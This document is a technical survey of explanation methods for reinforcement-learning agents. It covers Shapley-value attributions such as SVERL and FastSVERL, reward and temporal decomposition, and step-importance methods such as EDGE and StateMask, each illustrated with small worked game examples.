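Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of error in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, few enough to calculate the exact values for comparison. To estimate the conditional function, they trained a second network to predict the agent's action probabilities with random sets of features hidden. States that differ only in their hidden features give the network the same input, so its best prediction is the average over all the states that share the visible features, which is the conditional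 value.

The estimates had larger errors when the training states came from the agent's earlier play than when they came from its final policy, although the policy to explain was the same. Beechey and Şimşek then weighted each old record by

$$\frac{\pi(s_t, a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t, a_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the final policy and $\pi_t$ the policy that produced the record. This reduced the error but did not bring it down to the level achieved with fresh states. The weight compares how likely each policy is to take the recorded action, not how often each reaches the state, which may be part of the reason. Reweighting also can't supply states that are missing from the old records.

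In a much larger version of Mastermind, with 36 features and at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states, training converged reliably. This shows that the method can run at that size, but not that its answers are accurate, because nobody can calculate the exact values to compare them with.

### SHAP applied directly to agents

Many researchers have applied SHAP to agents without dealing with these issues. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) lists six studies that applied it to policies, published between 2019 and 2022 by Rizzo, Wang, He, Remman, Løver, Liessner and their co-authors. Two more, by Zhang and co-authors, applied it to estimates of a state's value. According to Beechey and colleagues, all eight studies implicitly assumed that the features of a state were independent, because the SHAP package offered only marginal approximations.

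Even so, some of their explanations may be right. If the features are nearly independent in the agent's play, the two methods give nearly the same values. If they aren't, the marginal values may still be informative if the network gives sensible outputs for unusual combinations of features. But a reader can't tell from the attributions alone whether either condition holds. The attributions also explain only a single output, and attributing the return that follows requires a different characteristic function.

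Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) still explain single outputs in *ReShap*. They recorded 1,000 plays by each trained agent in two Atari games and LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. For the Atari games, a network first compressed the screen images into 16 numbers. They then used SHAP to score how much each number contributed to the agent's choice in each state, and separately trained decision trees and other simple models to copy the agent's actions.

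Qian and colleagues warn that hiding features carelessly can create unnatural states, and they define the conditional function over the agent's own state distribution. However, their procedure just calls SHAP, and their description of the method doesn't explain how to estimate the conditional distribution. If they used one of the package's usual approximations, their values are marginal, even though the paper's formula is conditional. In LunarLander, the input includes the craft's height and whether each leg is touching the ground, so drawing features independently could put the craft high in the air with both legs on the ground.

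For policies that output one definite action, *ReShap* gives a formula that averages the actions themselves. Beechey and colleagues had already warned that this makes no sense when actions are separate choices. In LunarLander, for example, action 1 fires the left engine and action 3 fires the right engine, but their average is 2, the number for the main engine. For policies that output probabilities, *ReShap* also gives a formula that averages the probability of each action, which avoids this problem.

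## How can an attribution count the consequences of a move?

An attribution can count the consequences of a move by dividing up the return the agent actually goes on to collect. Beechey and colleagues do this in their SVERL framework ("Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning"). They hide some features from the agent in one state, let it play on to the end of the game, and measure how the return changes. SVERL also has separate attributions for the agent's choice and for an estimate of its return, and the three attributions can differ for the same feature in the same state.

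### Three characteristic functions

All three attributions use the ordinary Shapley formula and differ only in the characteristic function. As before, $s$ is the state to explain, $C$ is the set of known features, and $S$ is a state drawn at random from the agent's play. For the choice of action $a$, the function is

$$v_{\text{choice}}^{a}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

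This is the conditional average described earlier, although a marginal version would also be possible.

For outcomes, Beechey and colleagues build a modified policy $\mu_C$. In state $s$, the agent picks its action with these averaged probabilities. In every other state, it sees everything and plays as usual:

$$\mu_C(a \mid s') = \begin{cases} v_{\text{choice}}^{a}(C) & \text{if } s' = s \\ \pi(a \mid s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad v_{\text{outcome}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr]$$

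If some of the averaged actions are impossible in $s$, they drop those actions and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

For predictions, let $\hat V$ be an estimate of the return, made by the agent's network or by an onlooker:

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(S) \mid S_C = s_C\bigr]$$

Here, a missing feature changes only the estimate, because the agent still sees the whole state and plays normally. In the outcome calculation, a missing feature can change the agent's move, and the game continues from the resulting state.

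A small grid from their paper shows the outcome calculation. Each move subtracts 1 from the return, and reaching the goal adds 10. The right move is east from square 1 and north from every other square on the agent's route. With both coordinates, the agent's return from square 1 is 6. Six out of seven moves in its usual play go north, so with neither coordinate it goes north with probability 6/7. That move is invalid in square 1, so the agent loses 1 and stays where it is. It needs seven attempts on average to leave the square, and the six failed ones reduce its return to 0.

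Knowing only the $y$ coordinate raises the probability of going east to 1/3, for a return of 4, while knowing only $x$ restores the full return of 6. The Shapley values are therefore 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$. In square 2, going east is a mistake, and knowing only $y$ makes the agent more likely to do it there too, so $y$ gets a negative value.

### The road signs, with rewards

The self-driving car shows how the three attributions differ. Suppose each turn has a reward of −1 and arriving has a reward of 10. The first sign points right and reads 10 miles, and the second points left and reads 2 miles. A wrong turn at the second junction takes the car off the map and ends the journey with a return of −1.

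At the first junction, both roads lead to the destination in two turns, so the return is $10 - 2 = 8$ whatever the car sees. At the second junction, the correct turn gives $10 - 1 = 9$. Without the sign, the car would turn left half the time, so its average return would be $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1) = 4$. Either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction and bring the return back to 9, so the two features share the difference of 5 equally.

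| Junction | Choice of the turn taken | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: right, 10 miles | 0.25 each | 0 each | −0.25 each |
| Second: left, 2 miles | 0.25 each | 2.5 each | 0.25 each |

The two entries in each cell are for the direction and the distance. The sign affects the outcome only at the second junction.

The predictions have a different pattern. The return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second, so an onlooker who doesn't know where the car is would estimate 8.5. Seeing the first sign lowers the estimate by 0.5, and seeing the second raises it by 0.5. Half of each change is attributed to the sign's direction because this car only sees a sign pointing right when the destination is still far away.

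As with the choice, the equal shares depend on the rule for missing features. If the car turns at random whenever it can't see the direction, the direction gets all 5 at the second junction.

### When the estimate and the outcome disagree

In Tic-Tac-Toe, a player who never makes a mistake can always draw against a perfect opponent. Beechey and colleagues examine a position where such an agent must take the bottom-centre square or lose. A loss scores −1 and a draw scores 0.

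The agent always blocks, so its expected return is 0 in every position it reaches. No square can raise or lower an estimate that is always 0, so all nine prediction attributions are 0. The opponent's two marks get the highest outcome attributions because, without them, the agent would be less likely to block and more likely to lose.

A feature can also get a prediction attribution when it has no effect on play. Beechey and colleagues (2023) describe a grid where north is the right move from all four squares. The agent doesn't need to know its coordinates to play perfectly, so their outcome attributions are 0. But the expected return is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper row, for an average of 8.5. Knowing that the agent is in the lower row reduces the estimate from 8.5 to 8, so the $y$ coordinate gets a prediction attribution of −0.5 there.

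When researchers apply SHAP to an agent's value estimates, a feature may be essential for playing well even if its score is 0, or make no difference even if its score is large.

Attributions for the choice can mislead too. In another grid from the 2023 paper, the $x$ coordinate adds more than $y$ to the probability of the best move, but both contribute equally to the return because $x$ also makes the worst move more likely. An attribution for one action's probability doesn't show which other actions lose probability, or how bad they are.

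### From the first guess to the last

Beechey and colleagues use a small version of Mastermind in which the player tries to guess a hidden two-letter code made from A and B. The player has three guesses, and each wrong guess lowers the score by 1. After each guess, two clues show how many letters are correct and in the right position, and how many are correct but in the wrong position. In their example, the code is AB.

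The agent first guesses AA. The empty first row of the board gets positive attributions for this choice because it shows that the game has just started. It gets negative attributions for the prediction because the agent has no information about the code yet. Every feature gets 0 for the outcome because all four possible first guesses are equally good.

After guessing AA, the agent learns that one letter is in the right position, which leaves AB and BA. It tries BA. The clue now has a positive attribution for the outcome, because it helps the agent choose a sensible guess, but a negative one for the prediction, because a clue of 0 would have left only BB and made the next guess certain to succeed.

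After BA fails, only AB is left. The features that record the previous guess and its clues get high attributions for all three targets, because they identify the right guess, lead to the best possible return and show that success is certain.

A Minesweeper example shows why these values still need interpretation. In one position, unopened squares that hide mines had negative outcome attributions. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. The choice attributions supported this explanation, because each unopened square contributed positively to the probability that the agent would open it. The outcome attributions alone couldn't have established it.

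They also corrected an interpretation in their 2023 paper, which gave a plausible reason why the $y$ coordinate mattered more than $x$ in a taxi game. They had accidentally swapped the two values. They now say that their explanation considered only some combinations of features, whereas a Shapley value averages over all of them. Their mistake is a warning that people can easily find a convincing explanation for an attribution even when the numbers are wrong.

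### One agent in two games

Unlike an explanation of the agent's choice, an outcome attribution can distinguish the original key-and-door game from a second one in which opening the door earns nothing, if the agent's play is varied enough.

Suppose the agent fetches the key in half of its plays and takes the coin in the rest. At the door, the agent opens it if it has the key and walks around it if it doesn't. We want to explain the agent's return when it is at the door with the key.

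If the agent doesn't know whether it has the key, it opens half the time and walks round half the time, for an average return of 6. If it knows it has the key, it opens and gets 10. Its position makes no difference, because only those two actions are possible at the door. The outcome attribution is therefore 4 for the key and 0 for the position.

In the second game, the same agent opens the door and gets 0. Without knowing about the key, it would walk round half the time and average 1. The key's outcome attribution falls from 4 in the first game to −1 in the second, because seeing the key now makes the agent choose the worse action. The network and the choice attributions are the same in both games.

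However, if the agent always fetches the key, every outcome attribution is 0, even in the original game. The agent then takes only two actions, fetching the key at the start and opening the door at the end. If we hide the features at the door, the averaged policy gives each action a probability of one half. Fetching the key is impossible at the door, so rescaling makes the agent certain to open it. Likewise, it is certain to fetch the key at the start. Hiding the features never makes it take the coin or walk round, so SVERL never measures how much worse those moves would be.

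### Hiding a feature everywhere

SVERL's outcome function withholds information only in the state being explained. This shows how much a feature matters in that state, but it can miss a feature that the agent will need later. For the agent that takes the coin in half of its plays, all the outcome attributions at the start are 0, because whether it has the key affects its play only at the door, where the function no longer withholds that information.

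In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues compare this local version with a global one, which hides the features in every state:

$$v_{\text{global}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_C$ uses only the features in $C$ throughout the game. When the half-and-half agent can see everything, its expected return from the start is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 6.5$. If it never knows whether it has the key, it plays at random at the door, and its expected return falls to 4. The key feature's global attribution is 2.5, while its local attribution is 0.

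The global value is better for deciding which of an agent's sensors matter most over a whole game, but it doesn't show where a feature mattered. The 2.5 averages a contribution of 4 at the door with the key and 1 at the door without it, each reached in half of the plays. A large global value could come from one crucial state or from many small contributions.

The formula still depends on the starting state $s$. Averaging the global attributions over the states the agent reaches in play gives a single score per feature. In a grid where east was the right move from one square and north was right from the others, the scores were 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$.

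Averaging the local attributions doesn't always work. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's attributions for the probability of a given action always average to zero over the agent's own states, and so do its prediction attributions. In the road-sign example, the distance has a prediction attribution of −0.25 at the first junction and 0.25 at the second, which cancel because both are measured from the same average. Outcome attributions usually don't cancel, and the distance's average 1.25 over the two junctions.

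### Learning the attributions

Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ features requires averaging over the states for each of the $2^n$ subsets of features. A four-by-four Minesweeper board has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so one exact explanation can involve about 11 billion terms ($2^{16} \times 175{,}000$).

Beechey and Şimşek avoid most of this work by training networks to estimate the attributions, in a method called FastSVERL. One network estimates the characteristic function, and a second learns to output the Shapley values themselves. For a random subset $C$, its values for the features in $C$ should add up to the change that knowing those features makes:

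$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(v_s(C) - v_s(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i(s;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$\theta$ denotes the second network's parameters, and $\hat\phi_i$ is its estimate for feature $i$. The subsets come from a distribution based on the weights in the Shapley formula. After training, FastSVERL adds the same amount to every feature's estimate so that the total is correct.

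At the second road sign, each feature alone raises the return from 4 to 9, so the best fit before this correction is 5 for each. These sum to 10, but the total to divide is only 5, so the correction subtracts 2.5 from each. This gives the exact answer of 2.5 each.

Once trained, the second network can produce all the attributions for a state in one pass, even for states that weren't in its training data. Beechey and Şimşek prove that this approach gives the exact values for choices and predictions if the networks are flexible enough and perfectly trained.

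Outcomes are the hardest case because the agent follows a slightly different policy for each state to explain and each set of visible features, and each policy requires its own estimate of the return. With $n$ features, that makes $2^n$ estimates for every state. FastSVERL uses one value network for all of them, with the state to explain and the visible features as additional inputs.

This network can learn from new games played with features hidden, or from the agent's old training data. Reusing old data was faster in the tests, but it can help only if the agent made the relevant mistakes during training. A car that always turns left at the second junction, for instance, provides no examples of driving off the map. The value network also learns partly from its own estimates of later states, and there is no general proof that such training converges for deep networks.

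The main test used the 53-state version of Mastermind. Over 20 runs, the mean squared errors for choice probabilities, returns with hidden features and outcome attributions all fell below 0.01. This means the typical error was below 0.1, which is small relative to a large attribution but could change the sign of a small one. The final attributions were less accurate when the earlier networks were only approximate, because errors carried over from one network to the next.

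In a version with 15 features and over 100,000 states, Beechey and Şimşek could still check choices and predictions against exact values, and the errors were low. They couldn't compute exact outcome attributions at that size, so the evidence of accuracy for outcomes comes only from very small games.

They also trained the outcome networks on three much larger versions, with 24, 30 and 36 features. The attribution networks' final training losses were 0.16, 0.63 and 0.76. As with the choice attributions, these losses don't measure accuracy, but the number of training updates stayed at around 600,000, which is encouraging about the amount of computation needed.

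FastSVERL can take a promising shortcut and skip the first network. For each hidden set of features, it picks one random state that matches the visible features and uses the agent's action probability there. This is noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, the shortcut halved the total training time and made the choice attributions more accurate. Beechey and Şimşek haven't shown that it works for outcomes, where the return would still have to be estimated after sampling one action.

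### Splitting a value by type of reward

An outcome attribution of 4 for the key shows that seeing the key matters to the return, but not how much of the return comes from a treasure or a coin. Reward decomposition divides the expected return by type of reward instead of by input feature. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to explain an agent's choices.

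Suppose each reward belongs to a type $c$. The total value of an action is then the sum of its values for the separate types, and so is the difference between two actions:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^\pi(s,a) \qquad\qquad \Delta_c(s,a,b) = Q_c^\pi(s,a) - Q_c^\pi(s,b)$$

In the key-and-door game, the three types are the treasure behind the door, the coin, and the reward for taking the detour round the door. For the first move, the values are:

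| First move | Treasure | Coin | Detour | Total $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Take the coin | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | +10 | −1 | −2 | +7 |

The bottom row is close to the answer a person would give. The agent fetches the key because it expects the treasure, even though it will miss the coin and the detour's reward. In a game with many types of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the treasure alone is enough, because 10 is greater than $1 + 2$.

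This requires a change to training. The game has to report each type of reward separately, and the network needs a value output for each type and action. Each output learns from its own type of reward, but they all have to assume the same next action, the one with the highest total:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^*) \qquad\qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

The arrow means training moves the estimate on the left towards the target on the right. If each type used its own best action instead, the treasure output would be 10, based on the agent opening the door, and the detour output would be 2, based on the agent walking round. The total for fetching the key would be 12, which is impossible because the agent can't do both.

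When an agent chooses its actions by comparing these totals, the explanation uses the same numbers the agent used to choose. This is an advantage over a separate model built after training. A researcher could also keep an existing agent's policy fixed and learn the separate values from its play. Those values would describe what the agent's moves lead to, but the agent wouldn't have used them to choose.

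Beechey and colleagues point out that the method works only if the reward can be decomposed. Chess has a single reward for the result, so there is nothing to split unless a designer adds rewards for things such as capturing pieces, and an agent trained on those might play differently. Even when a game has several types of reward, the choice of types affects the explanation. If the coin and the detour counted as one type called "small rewards", the same difference of 7 would be $10 - 3$, and the reader wouldn't know that part of the loss came from the second screen.

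The outputs are also estimates, so if the door stopped giving a reward after training, the treasure's value would stay at 10, as an undivided value would. Running roll-outs from both first moves and counting the rewards by type would reveal the error.

### Splitting a value by time

A value can also be split by when the rewards arrive. For the next $N$ rewards,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_{t+k+1} \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\bigr] + \gamma^N\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[V^\pi(S_{t+N}) \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\bigr]$$

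where the agent follows $\pi$ after action $a$, and the last term covers everything after the first $N$ rewards. In the key-and-door game, $N = 2$ covers the whole game:

| First move | First reward | Second reward | Total $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the coin | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | −1 | +8 | +7 |

This split shows that the agent accepts an immediate loss of 1 for a gain of 8 one step later. It needs no labels for the types of reward, so it also works in games where the reward is a single number at each step.

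Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) train networks to make such estimates in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. For each action, the network predicts the next $N$ expected rewards instead of a single value. They report that agents already trained on Atari games could be retrained this way with little effect on performance. The separate outputs also allow a saliency map to be drawn for a reward expected at a particular time.

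Chance can make the network's prediction ambiguous. If a reward of 10 is certain to arrive but is equally likely to come on the fifth or the fifteenth step, the network should predict 5 for each of those steps, ignoring discounting. It should predict the same if two rewards of 5 are certain to arrive, one on each step. Roll-outs can reveal the difference because each one records the rewards of a single play instead of an average.

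## Which moves decided the result of a game?

Feature attribution divides the credit for a choice or a return among the parts of one screen. Someone who has watched an agent win a 200-move game may instead want to divide the credit for the win among the moves, since most probably made little difference.

### The gap between the best and worst moves

A simple measure comes from HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018 for choosing which moments of play to show people. It scores a state by the gap between its best and worst action values:

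$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

In the key-and-door game, this is the loss from the wrong action, which is 7 at the start, 8 at the door with the key, and 2 at the door without it.

The score takes almost no computation if the agent already has $Q$ estimates, but it is only as accurate as they are. Like VIPER's weight, it also depends heavily on the worst action, even if no sensible player would take it. LazyMDP, a method from 2022, uses the gap between the best action's value and the average value. If every action counts equally, the gap is $10 - 6.5 = 3.5$ at the start and $10 - 6 = 4$ at the door with the key.

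### Replacing moves with random ones

A researcher with a simulator can measure the importance of a move without any $Q$ estimates, by replacing it with a random move, letting the agent play on, and seeing how far the return falls. If a random move in the key-and-door game takes either action with probability 1/2, the results are:

| Random moves | Average return | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
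| First only | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Second only | 6 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 6 |

With only the first move random, half the plays earn 10 and half earn 3. With only the second move random, the agent has the key but opens the door only half the time, for an average of 6. With both random, the plays with the key still average 6, but those without it average 2.

The losses from randomising each move separately sum to 7.5, but randomising both together loses only 6. A good choice at the door is worth 4 more than a random one if the agent has the key, but only 1 more if it doesn't, so the second choice matters more if the first was right. The first choice also matters more if the second is right, because the key is worth less to an agent that may not use it.

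Shapley values can divide the loss of 6 fairly, with the two steps as the players. The characteristic function is the average return when the agent chooses the moves in a group and the rest are random:

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(6 - 4) + (10 - 6.5)\bigr] = 2.75 \qquad \phi_{\text{second}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(6.5 - 4) + (10 - 6)\bigr] = 3.25$$

A game of 200 moves has $2^{200}$ such groups, so a researcher could only estimate these values from a sample.

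Shapley values account for the overlap between moves, but a random move is still a poor substitute for a sensible alternative. Suppose the first screen also had eight pits, each of which ended the game with a return of 0. A random first move would then earn 1.3 on average, and its loss would rise from 3.5 to 8.7. The HIGHLIGHTS score would rise from 7 to 10. By both measures, the first move would then seem more important than the second, although any competent player would avoid the pits and the choice between the key and the coin would not have changed. Comparing the key with the coin directly avoids this problem, but someone has to choose which alternative to compare.

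### Finding the moves that predict the result

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) identifies important steps in an agent's games from recorded states, actions and final rewards alone, so a researcher can use it without access to the agent's policy or value network.

EDGE first runs each recorded game through a recurrent network, which turns every step into a list of numbers and also produces a summary of the whole game. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then converts each step into a single number. It takes into account how similar the steps are to one another and how similar the games are. Finally, a linear formula predicts the result $y_i$ of game $i$:

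$$y_i = \sum_t w_t f_t^{(i)} + \epsilon_i$$

Here $f_t^{(i)}$ is the number for step $t$, $\epsilon_i$ is noise, and the weight $w_t$ gives the importance of the step. For results such as a win or a loss, EDGE uses a classifier with separate weights for each result.

In the basic version, step 50 has the same weight in every game. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues also look for steps that are closely correlated with those with large weights. Another version uses a small network to produce different weights for each game.

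A step that predicts the result may not have caused it. For example, when an agent fetches the key in half of its plays and then makes the better move at the door, every play with the key ends with 10 and every play with the coin ends with 3. The first and second moves each predict the result perfectly, and so would a lamp on the door screen that lit up whenever the agent had the key. We can't tell from the recordings how to divide the weight among them. If the agent always fetched the key, every result would be 10 and there would be no differences to predict.

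Guo and colleagues give an example of a Pong game that the agent lost, in which EDGE highlighted the last few steps, when the agent missed the ball. They take this to mean that the agent was caught out of position. But an earlier mistake may have put it out of position, and by the last few steps it may have been unable to reach the ball.

### Testing the chosen steps

To test such explanations, Guo and colleagues take the steps with the highest importance and find the longest unbroken run among them. They replay the game up to that run, make the agent move at random until the run ends, and then let it finish the game normally. The fidelity score, with the sign that later work uses, is

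$$\log p_d - \log p_l$$

where $p_d$ is the change in the result as a share of the largest possible change, and $p_l$ is the length of the run as a share of the game. A run that covers 10 per cent of the game and changes the result by half the maximum scores $\log 5 \approx 1.6$. If the run covers 20 per cent, the same change scores only about 0.9.

This test intervenes in the game, so it can catch an explanation that relies only on correlation. However, it ignores important steps outside the longest run, as Guo and colleagues partly acknowledge when they suggest testing several runs. The formula also has no finite value when the agent wins anyway, because $p_d$ is then 0, so the average depends on how researchers treat those games.

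Guo and colleagues tested EDGE mainly on Pong and two contests between simulated humanoid robots: You-Shall-Not-Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, and Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shoot-out. In all three games, EDGE had higher fidelity than saliency maps computed over time, two kinds of network that select parts of their own input, and an earlier method called RUDDER.

In a related test that is easier to interpret, Guo and colleagues found the 30 steps that were most often important in games the agent had won, then made it move at random at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points with the steps chosen by EDGE and by 30 with those chosen by the next best method. In the two robot games, it fell by 35 and 43 points with EDGE and by 34 and 41 with the next best method. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated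 runs, so EDGE's advantage is clear only in Pong.

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) applied the idea in *AIRS* to agents for security tasks, such as altering malware and exploiting the rules of blockchain mining. In their survey, Cheng and colleagues describe AIRS as a network that learns from recorded trajectories how much each state contributes to the final reward, so that it can explain one chosen trajectory. They warn that such methods depend on the quality of the recordings and are limited in what they can measure about states missing from them.

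### Finding critical states in a video

A video of a game often shows the states but not the player's actions. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Deep State Identifier for this case. The method trains one network to predict the return from the video and another, the detector, to give each frame a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying each frame by its number hides the frames rated unimportant.

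Three terms in the detector's training determine which frames it keeps. The first rewards it if the predictor can still predict the return from the frames that remain. The second penalises it for keeping many frames, and the third rewards it if the predictor does badly with only the discarded frames. After training, the detector can score a new video by itself.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a grid game in which the agent must find a key, unlock a room and reach a ball. They compared the detector's choices with the states that they had marked as critical themselves. Its F1 score, which combines how many critical states it found with how many of its choices were correct, was 80 per cent. With only the first training term, the score was 69 per cent. The average confidence that a state was critical varied with the situation:

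| State | Confidence (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary states | 54 |
| Trying the locked door without the key | 51 |
| Opening another door without the key | 67 |
| Picking up the key | 78 |
| Opening another door with the key | 81 |
| Opening the locked door | 88 |

The detector thus scored opening a door higher if the agent already had the key. But a state can be useful for predicting the return without offering an important choice. In the key-and-door game, the first screen is identical in every play, so a network can't use it to distinguish a return of 10 from a return of 3. It can use the door screen, which shows whether the agent has the key. A detector trained on videos of the agent that fetches the key half the time would keep the door screen and could discard the first one, even though the first move caused the difference in return.

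In Pong, making the agent move at random in the detector's top 30 states lowered its win rate by 78 percentage points, or by 86 if the detector had learned from several policies. Liu and colleagues compare this with the 65-point fall that Guo and colleagues reported for EDGE. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, random moves in 30 randomly chosen states also lowered the win rate by about 55 points. That is more than Guo and colleagues reported for any of the methods they compared with EDGE, which suggests that the two experiments did not disrupt the agent's play equally. It is probably fairer to compare the detector's 78-point fall with the 55-point fall for randomly chosen states.

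The detector also transferred poorly to new policies. When Liu and colleagues trained it on videos of one policy and used it to attack others, the win rate fell by only 31 to 40 points, compared with 50 to 63 points for attacks at random states. Training it on several policies solved most of this problem, and the win rate then fell by 77 to 85 points.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model of the same design to tell two policies apart instead of predicting returns. Both policies reached the ball, but one always entered a wrong room after picking up the key. The model gave its highest scores to the states inside that room.

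### Randomising as many moves as possible

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, make random replacement part of the training. They keep the agent's policy fixed and train a second network, the mask, which receives each state and outputs the probability of replacing the agent's move with a random one. The less likely the mask is to replace a move, the more important StateMask considers it. Training tries to keep the expected return close to the agent's own:

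$$\min_\theta \bigl|\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\bar\pi)\bigr|$$

Here $\eta$ is the expected return, $\bar\pi$ is the agent, and $\pi_\theta$ is the agent with some of its moves replaced by a mask with parameters $\theta$.

A mask that never replaced a move would achieve a difference of 0, so the method also requires a minimum share of random moves. In practice, a term in the training objective rewards the mask for replacing moves. Cheng and colleagues set this term's weight to 0 in five of their ten games, so the objective did not favour replacing moves in those games. However, the fidelity scores changed little in the two games where they varied the weight.

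The ten games included Pong, Connect 4, the card game DouDizhu, the strategy game StarCraft II and the two robot contests. The masks changed the agents' average return by 5 per cent on average, from nothing in CartPole to 15 per cent in DouDizhu. StateMask had the highest fidelity scores in every game, compared with EDGE, LazyMDP and a method called Value-max. In the related test, with 10 per cent of the steps under attack, the win rates fell by these percentage points:

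| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Connect 4 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask's lead is large in Pong but small in Connect 4. With 30 per cent of the steps under attack, all four methods lowered the win rate in StarCraft II by 97 points, so the test no longer showed any difference between them. EDGE's result of 2.6 in You-Shall-Not-Pass is far below the 35 that Guo and colleagues reported. The two experiments chose the number of steps to attack differently, which is another reason not to compare such figures across papers.

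The comparison doesn't show that StateMask is better than HIGHLIGHTS. Cheng and colleagues cite HIGHLIGHTS as a source for Value-max, but Value-max scores a state by its value $V(s)$, not by the gap between the values of its actions, as HIGHLIGHTS does. In the key-and-door game, $V$ is 10 both at the start and at the door with the key, so Value-max gives the two states the same score. $V$ is also high in every state where a player is certain to win whatever move it makes. LazyMDP's score is much closer to that of HIGHLIGHTS.

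StateMask is better than the prediction methods at distinguishing critical decisions from critical states. In Kick-And-Defend, it marked the kick as important and the ball's flight towards the goal as unimportant, because the kicker can't affect the ball once it is in flight. A network that only predicted the result might well rate the flight as more important, because it shows where the ball is going.

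The method still has the problem with random moves. It excludes the agent's chosen move from the random ones, so in the key-and-door game the single-move losses would be 7 and 8 instead of 3.5 and 4. For a humanoid robot, a random action is a random setting of 17 controls, which may make it fall over. A high score then shows that staying upright mattered at that moment, but it isn't evidence that the robot's choice of route mattered.

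Importance also depends on how much randomising the researcher demands. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version in which the mask gets a fixed bonus for every random move and is trained to maximise the return plus the bonuses. Suppose the bonus is 3 in the key-and-door game, and random moves may again coincide with the agent's own. The best mask then randomises the first move, and randomises the move at the door only if the agent doesn't have the key. The average return is 6 and the average bonus 4.5, for a total of 10.5, while randomising nothing gives 10. The first move therefore counts as unimportant, although randomising it alone lowers the average return by 3.5.

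RICE assumes that a random move is never better on average than the agent's own. This assumption fails if an agent makes a consistent mistake. For example, when the agent walks round the door with the key in hand, a random move would raise the expected return from 2 to 6. The original StateMask does not need the assumption, because it penalises a change in the return in either direction. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may miss a good move and a bad one in the same game if their effects on the result cancel out. The mask could then randomise both without changing the return.

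### Giving credit while the agent learns

A learning agent faces a similar problem, called credit assignment. Discounting gives a move less credit the longer ago it was, whatever it contributed. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) trains a recurrent network to predict the return and then divides that prediction among the steps, so that an early move can receive its reward at once. Guo and colleagues later used RUDDER as an explanation method, and in their Pong test, using it lowered the win rate by 20 percentage points.

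A return can be divided among moves by crediting each with the change in predicted return that follows it. For the agent that fetches the key half the time, the prediction is 6.5 at the start, 10 once it has the key, and still 10 after it opens the door. Fetching the key therefore gets 3.5, and opening the door gets 0 because the agent always opens the door when it can. In the same play, random replacement gives opening the door a loss of 4. Both figures for opening the door are correct. The 0 is the change in predicted return after the move, and the 4 is how much the agent would lose if a random move replaced its choice.

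In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to assign credit. The model reads a record of the game and lists the earlier events that best explain an outcome, with a weight for each. A separate program then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights. It can repeat this for the events themselves, up to a chosen depth, without changing the total reward.

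Suppose the model attributes a final reward of 10 to opening the door, with weight 0.6, and fetching the key, with weight 0.4. At depth 1, these moves receive 6 and 4. At depth 2, if the model attributes opening the door to having fetched the key, its credit of 6 passes to fetching the key, which then receives all 10. The credit each move receives therefore depends as much on the depth as on the explanation, and neither result matches the Shapley values of 3.25 and 2.75.

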